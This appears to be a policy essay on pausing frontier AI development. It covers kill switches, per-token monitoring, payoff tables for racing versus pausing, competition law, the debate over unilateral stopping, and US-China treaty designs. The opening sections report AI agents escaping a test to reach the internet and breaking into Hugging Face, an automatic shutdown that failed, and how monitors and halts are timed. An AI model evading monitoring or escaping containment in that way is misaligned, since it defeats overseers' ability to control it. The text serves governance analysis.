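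OpenAI can halt research jobs through a central system called Control Room. The system cuts models off at the servers that run them, so they stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not each researcher has written a stop function. The delay exists because the servers briefly store a model's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the frontier models in research also stop.

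A 35-second halt would have helped little in September if staff had still taken hours to order it. OpenAI therefore also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. With an alert after 15 minutes and a halt 35 seconds later, the September agent would have had about 16 minutes online. A large group of agents could still do a lot in that time. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and if each acted every ten seconds, they would take almost a million actions in 16 minutes. The automatic shutdown in September failed, so OpenAI needs to test the new one regularly.

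OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It treats staff use as much riskier than research because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions. At this stage it also replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. This process comes close to separating the discovery of capabilities from permission to deploy them, but OpenAI grants the permission itself.

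### The cost of monitoring

The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the September alert was of this kind, the run continued about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

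OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent applies only to the inference compute (used to run models) that it monitors. OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work used 30 per cent of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add about 6 per cent to the total. The estimate excludes engineering work and research delays, which OpenAI called a "great cost" without giving a figure.

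### What voluntary pauses can and can't show

These cases show that a large developer can halt most of its frontier training within days, keep serving customers and start again. It can also build a switch that stops research jobs throughout the company. A regulator could use that switch to enforce a pause, but would need its own way to confirm that the switch covered every job, since the company could otherwise run some work outside it.

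The cases provide little evidence about how a company would respond to a pause it did not want. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the timing, decided which models to include and could resume when they liked, so they had little reason to cheat. A developer ordered to pause might claim that a model was just below the level the order covered, move a run to rented chips, or challenge the order in court. The sample is also biased, because companies impose on themselves only the pauses they think they can tolerate. OpenAI got through an 11-day halt, but that doesn't show that it would accept one lasting six months.

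A voluntary pause can make a compulsory one easier. Staff learn which jobs they can stop safely, and managers have to define terms such as "most capable models". A regulator could ask for records of these lessons and definitions before writing its own rules.

### Ending on a date, a test result or outside approval

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, and it limits the harm from a mistaken pause. But the date arrives whether or not anyone has solved the problem, and a reluctant company can wait for it. Dates also slip. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted about a year while governments worked on safety rules.

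Ending a pause when a model or safeguard passes a test gives the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. But the condition has to be a result. OpenAI could test whether it had closed the DNS gap, but it could complete "additional red-teaming" no matter what the red team found. A developer may also pass by trying repeatedly. If an unsafe system has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer that makes small changes and tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9^10). A regulator can prevent this by choosing the test in advance, limiting the number of attempts and using new tasks each time.

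The test for ending a pause can also be impossible to pass. If Westover is right that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, a pause that ends only with such a case is a ban until the science improves. Lawmakers may want such a ban, but they should say that it is one.

If ending a pause requires outside approval, the reviewers can consider problems that nobody thought to include in a test. However, they may prolong the pause because they fear blame, or end it too soon because they give in to pressure.

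Combining all three is probably best. The regulator would publish the test when the pause began, outside evaluators would run it, and the reviewer would have perhaps 30 days to give a decision with reasons. If the reviewer missed the deadline, work paused over a minor fault could resume automatically. Work paused over an escape could stay halted, and a court could order the reviewer to decide.

### Progress stored up during a pause

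A pause can stop a developer from training larger models without stopping everything that makes them possible. The developer can keep buying chips, gather data from customers, have existing models write training material, and test new methods in small experiments. When the pause ends, the developer can use all of this at once. People call this accumulated potential an overhang.

If a developer's compute grows 2.5 times and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 7.5 times a year. After a *t*-year pause that stops only large training runs, the next model could therefore use 7.5^*t* times as much effective compute as the last one. If research on methods continues at half speed, efficiency grows by a factor of √3 a year instead of 3.

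| Length of pause | Only large runs stop | Research on methods also slows by half | The developer also adds no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.06 times | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| Six weeks | 1.26 times | 1.18 times | 1.07 times |
| One year | 7.5 times | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Two years | 56 times | 19 times | 3 times |

Stored-up progress was therefore a minor concern for the pauses of 2026. It becomes serious when a pause lasts a year or more, covers only large runs and ends without further limits. A known end date probably makes it worse, because every company can prepare its largest run to start that day.

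A developer in this example gets no further than it would have without the pause, but the danger is that it gets there in one step. Without a pause, it would have trained several models on the way to a 56-fold increase and could have learned from the faults of each. After a two-year pause, it might skip all of those models, and safeguards that worked on its last model might fail on the next. The developer could even end up further ahead than if it had never paused, if researchers who couldn't train large models worked harder on efficiency.

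One reply is to restart in steps. If each new model could use at most three times the effective compute of the one before, the developer would need four models to cover a 56-fold increase, because 3^3 is 27 and 3^4 is 81. With three months of testing after each, that would take at least a year. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it used smaller runs to gather evidence before its largest one. A regulator would find this limit harder to enforce, because it can count chips but would have to estimate how much a developer's methods had improved.

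A regulator could also limit what companies store up during a pause by restricting research and chip purchases as well as training, but that would make the pause more expensive and harder to verify. A long pause might reduce chip purchases anyway, because investors would be less willing to pay for chips that no one could use for training. This effect would be weaker if existing models sold well, because developers would still need more chips to serve customers and could switch those chips to training later.

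Safety research can accumulate during a pause too. An abrupt restart is less dangerous if researchers have spent the pause learning to monitor and control stronger models. This is a reason to require safety work during a long pause, although some of it can only be done on the stronger models that the pause prevents.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for some of this work. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the respiratory tract. The government asked scientists who already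 had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. It set no end date and planned to lift the pause once it had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund.

The pause had two main exemptions. Researchers could continue to study naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the work to make those viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially halted 21 projects and let ten of them resume over the next three years. Narrow exemptions kept useful work going, but the agency that funded the research also decided whether to exempt it.

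NIH also had to decide what the pause covered. In 2016 it concluded that the pause did not apply to experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which it funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. NIH required the researchers to stop and notify it if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed that it had failed to report this promptly. Such a condition depends on researchers reporting their results, as would a rule requiring an AI developer to stop when its own tests reached a threshold.

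The review that ended the pause took most of three years. NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study that ran to more than 1,000 pages. In May 2016, an expert advisory board recommended that the government give extra scrutiny to the small share of experiments that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department set up a panel to review such proposals before they were funded, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

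This is a useful precedent because a temporary halt was replaced by a process for approving individual projects. The restart was gradual, since each project the new policy covered had to pass the panel's review before it received money. But the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and the health department kept the panel's members and reasoning largely secret.

The comparison with AI is weaker on enforcement and on progress stored up during a pause. The government could stop these experiments by withholding its own money, but frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own research. Virus laboratories also had no equivalent of a growing stock of chips, so their gradual return to work is poor evidence that AI developers would restart slowly. The 2017 policy didn't settle the matter permanently, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for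 dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules.

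## Pausing while rival companies and countries continue

A company or country that pauses bears most of the losses itself, while everyone benefits from the reduced danger. Rivals that continue may also take its customers or its lead.

### Two companies, two sets of payoffs

Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a market worth 100. They split it evenly if both pause or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also risks a disaster that would cost each company 200, whoever caused it.

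Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 per cent if one company races and 7.5 per cent if both do. A company that races alone then has an expected payoff of 80 − (0.05 × 200) = 70. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Low danger | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A races | 70, 10 | 35, 35 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets 70 by racing and 50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 10 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 35, although each would get 50 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

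Now suppose racing is four times as dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster if one company races and 30 per cent if both do.

| High danger | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| A races | 40, −20 | −10, −10 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A joint pause can last because neither company gains by breaking it, but a race can last too. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to pause.

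Several facts determine which situation the companies are in:

- **Shared danger.** Racing alone wins an extra 30 of the market, so it stops being worthwhile once one racer creates more than a 15 per cent chance of disaster. The companies act on the danger they believe in. If the true chance is 20 per cent but they think it is 5, they will race.
- **Danger from an extra racer.** In the high-danger table, a second racer adds 10 percentage points. If it added more than 15, each company would do better to pause whatever the other did.
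- **Size of the lead.** A company far ahead loses less by pausing. If pausing alone cost A only 10 of the market, A would pause in the high-danger case even while B raced. In the low-danger case it would still race.
- **Visibility of cheating.** Suppose the companies in the low-danger table agree to a one-year pause, and the payoffs build up evenly over the year. If B secretly races and A resumes as soon as it finds out, B gains only if the secret lasts more than about five months.

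Penalties can have the same effect as greater danger. If a company that broke the pause were certain to pay a fine of 30, its payoff in the low-danger table would fall from 70 to 40, and it would prefer to keep pausing. If it had only an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed 40. Penalties also help when the danger is high. A certain fine of 20 would lower the confidence A needs in B from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

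The AI Futures Project thinks companies that trusted the same risk assessments could reduce their risks step by step, each continuing as long as the others did. It calls this arrangement very fragile, because one defector could lead the rest to resume racing. If five companies each had an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all five complied would be about 59 per cent.

### Joint pauses and competition law

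Companies that agree to pause together may break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without asking whether the agreements did any good, and they could see a joint promise not to train or release better models as a limit on output. Violations can lead to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

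European Union law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

A safety motive may not be a defence under competition law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 and said that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress. Agreements on testing standards carry much less legal risk, because courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition.

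Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A joint pause could protect the leading companies' market shares and let them charge more for existing models. They would probably also have to exchange information about chips and training schedules, which could help them coordinate on other things.

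In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and prepare safeguards.
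5. Work resumes once it meets set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get developers to pause together: public pressure, a contract between them, a shared auditor, and a law. They identified competition law as a serious obstacle, most of all for a contract. A shared auditor might not solve the problem, because American courts can rule that companies coordinating through a common partner have made an illegal agreement.

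In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The legally safest option is a law ordering every company to pause, because the companies would then be obeying the government. American law generally lets them lobby for such a law together. Congress could also exempt a pause agreement from competition law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence, a power the government used in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A Justice Department letter saying it doesn't intend to sue would be quicker to get but would not stop customers from suing. Any exemption should cover only named steps for a fixed time, with officials present at the companies' meetings.

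A company may pause on its own, and rivals may independently decide to follow. Saying "we will pause if you do" is legally riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition even when nobody accepted them.

### The debate about stopping alone

*Against SURA*, a post by the writer Scott Alexander, criticised a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" and set off a public argument in November 2026. According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA is the position that companies that take alignment seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Under the same definition, employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others continue.

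Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, or failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But he thinks a worldwide pause probably won't happen. Under his fallback, Plan C, the careful companies build as large a lead as they can, use it to make one system safe, and release that system just before less careful rivals catch up. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, and that SURA would ruin it by removing the careful companies and people. In a later reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he compares SURA to demanding that Ukraine surrender because war is evil.

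Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander on economic grounds. Monitoring and delays cost money, and companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect the views in it.

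Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for Plan A to fail, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But one person resigning and speaking out does not remove every careful person from AI. Mowshowitz thinks public resignations raise the alarm effectively, and expects reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C. He also argues that building more capable AI uses up the time available to prepare.

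Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C fails the basic moral test of whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly seeking American dominance. Under both, a group convinced of its own goodness accelerates to arrive before the bad people. This objection is strong because rivals can't see a company's motives, so a company racing for the sake of safety gives them much the same reason to race as a greedy one does.

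Pace, who works on the forum LessWrong, offers a different comparison from Alexander's. Suppose Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace suggests that the government should stop both groups. An AI company chooses to join the race, unlike Ukraine in Alexander's comparison, which didn't choose its war.

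Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop even if their rivals continue, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei's plan amounted to slowing to 50, but Amodei's second essay led him to change the figure to 85. The comparison leaves out competitors, whose AI development also puts humanity at risk. If one company stops, the others can still cause a catastrophe.

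Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a careful company adds by racing and whether stopping would influence anyone else. If the company adds a lot, it should stop even if it influences no one, as in the case above where a second racer adds more than 15 points. If less careful rivals would soon reach the same point without it, Alexander's fallback makes more sense. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

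Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that ends if nobody follows. The company would stop training frontier models and move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It would define the pause to suit its own organisation, then work with others on a common definition. In the low-danger table, a company that pauses alone for one month of a year loses about 2 points. If its rival then pauses too and keeps to the pause, the company gains nearly 14 points over the other eleven months. The attempt is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 15 per cent chance of following.

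This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company can resume before it loses its lead. But Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies don't tend to act on such evidence. It might also resume too early because it wanted to.

### The American lead over China

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that American models were 4 to 8 months ahead of China's. It thought China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. This implies China would advance at a third to two-thirds of its previous speed.

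The table assumes a six-month lead and a halt to all American work on more capable models.

| Length of US halt | Lead left if China keeps its full speed | Lead left if China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.5 months | 5.25 months |
| Three months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Six months | None | 3 months |
| One year | China is 6 months ahead | None |

The half-speed column may be optimistic, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale until they caught up. Their progress might not slow much until the American lead was nearly gone.

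Most of the measures companies and lawmakers discussed in 2026 are much milder than a halt. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days because research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period throughout the transition to advanced AI would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of a 4-to-8-month lead over China, unless the wait also slowed China.

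### Copying, theft and export controls

The lead also depends on how easily China can distil or steal American work. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep a foreign government out of their systems. If they race to superhuman AI with weak security, China could have the same model almost immediately. Slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

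America's lead also depends on chips. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's computing power and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. The gap between actual models in 2026 is shorter, perhaps because copying reduces the lead. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion, which mainly required disclosure and testing, would add 1 to 2 per cent to training costs and reduce the computing advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

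Those laws were far weaker than a pause, and a one-year halt could use up between half and all of a one- to two-year lead. But export decisions could matter about as much. Alexander cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States also sold China advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, cutting the advantage from 10 times to two would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

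A government that wants to pause can preserve some of its lead by enforcing export controls. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Tighter controls could make China less willing to negotiate, but a larger American lead might give China more reason to want a deal.

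### The case against giving up any of the lead

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. It argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress people on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power between countries. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of the same concern, but supports slowing down.

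On the strictest version of this view, the United States shouldn't slow down at all. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could become permanent, so a country that pauses just before that point might never catch up. American officials may also learn too late how far China has advanced, particularly if China keeps its best models secret.

The risk that rivals will overtake is a good argument against a long pause with no plan for restarting, but a weaker one against a short or conditional pause. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it, although this works only if the United States has good intelligence on China's progress and companies can restart quickly. China might also follow the American example. If it didn't, the United States would still have gained experience that could help later negotiations.

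Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who disagree about the race. Sarah Kreps argues that developing AI faster could make the world more stable by shortening the dangerous period when nobody knows who is close to a breakthrough and governments may miscalculate. Miles Brundage warns that racing leads companies to cut corners and could cause accidents, misuse or war. James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If Fearon is right, losing the lead would be less disastrous than Anthropic's paper suggests.

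Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

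### Two designs for an international agreement

Lifland names two possible agreements. One is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The other is Plan A from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table compares them with what the two governments agreed to in September 2026.

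| | MIRI treaty draft | Plan A | September 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The United States and China, then other countries | The United States and China, then in effect the whole world | The United States and China |
| What it limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | All new training at first, then secret research and the location of chips | Nothing |
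| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Destruction of data centres | None |
| Standing | Researchers' proposal | Researchers' proposal | In effect as a political commitment |

The treaty draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a monitored site. At the chip speed used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so unmonitored groups of chips could do little large-scale training. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Like any limit on small-scale research, this ban would be much harder to enforce.

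The draft's penalties are severe because its drafters think a single violation could be fatal for everyone. Members could sabotage or bomb a project that was close to superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. This greatly lowers the value of cheating in the payoff tables, but it also creates a risk of war over mistaken intelligence reports.

Plan A, which hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, would allow AI development to continue, but in the open. Countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause new training, probably by restricting chips to running existing models. After long negotiations, training would resume under "Total Research Transparency", which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. A company that discovered a better method would therefore gain little advantage over its rivals.

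The two governments would also make sure that every AI chip went to a data centre both could audit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander considers this easy for new chips, because the few companies that design or make them are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Those companies would sell only to licensed customers.

If the agreement collapses, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can quickly destroy the other's chips. The AI Futures Project included it because a long slowdown would leave many chips free for a sudden race afterwards, which is the problem of stored-up progress on a larger scale. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres could invite attack, since a government might strike first during a false alarm for fear of losing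 its own chips. The plan would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and Friedman thinks it treats the two host countries as convenient locations and overlooks their governments' own interests.

Even with better safeguards, negotiation would take time. The AI Futures Project expects that the two countries would find it harder to agree on auditors than the US government would find it to choose them alone. If the countries reached a deal before the verification methods were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

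### The US–China incident channel

Talks between the US and China have produced much less than either design. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) also reports that the two countries will speed up work on military crisis communications.

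The channel could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. If American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government could tell the Chinese government that it was an accident. The channel would not reveal a secret training run, and neither government promised to limit anything.

Chinese official sources describe the talks favourably but don't mention a pause. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the pre-summit consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. China later called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must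 develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Xi's remark is compatible with a limit on AI development but does not commit China to one.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described that round as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could agree on common release requirements without a treaty on computing power, but such requirements would not cover models that a company or government kept for its own use.
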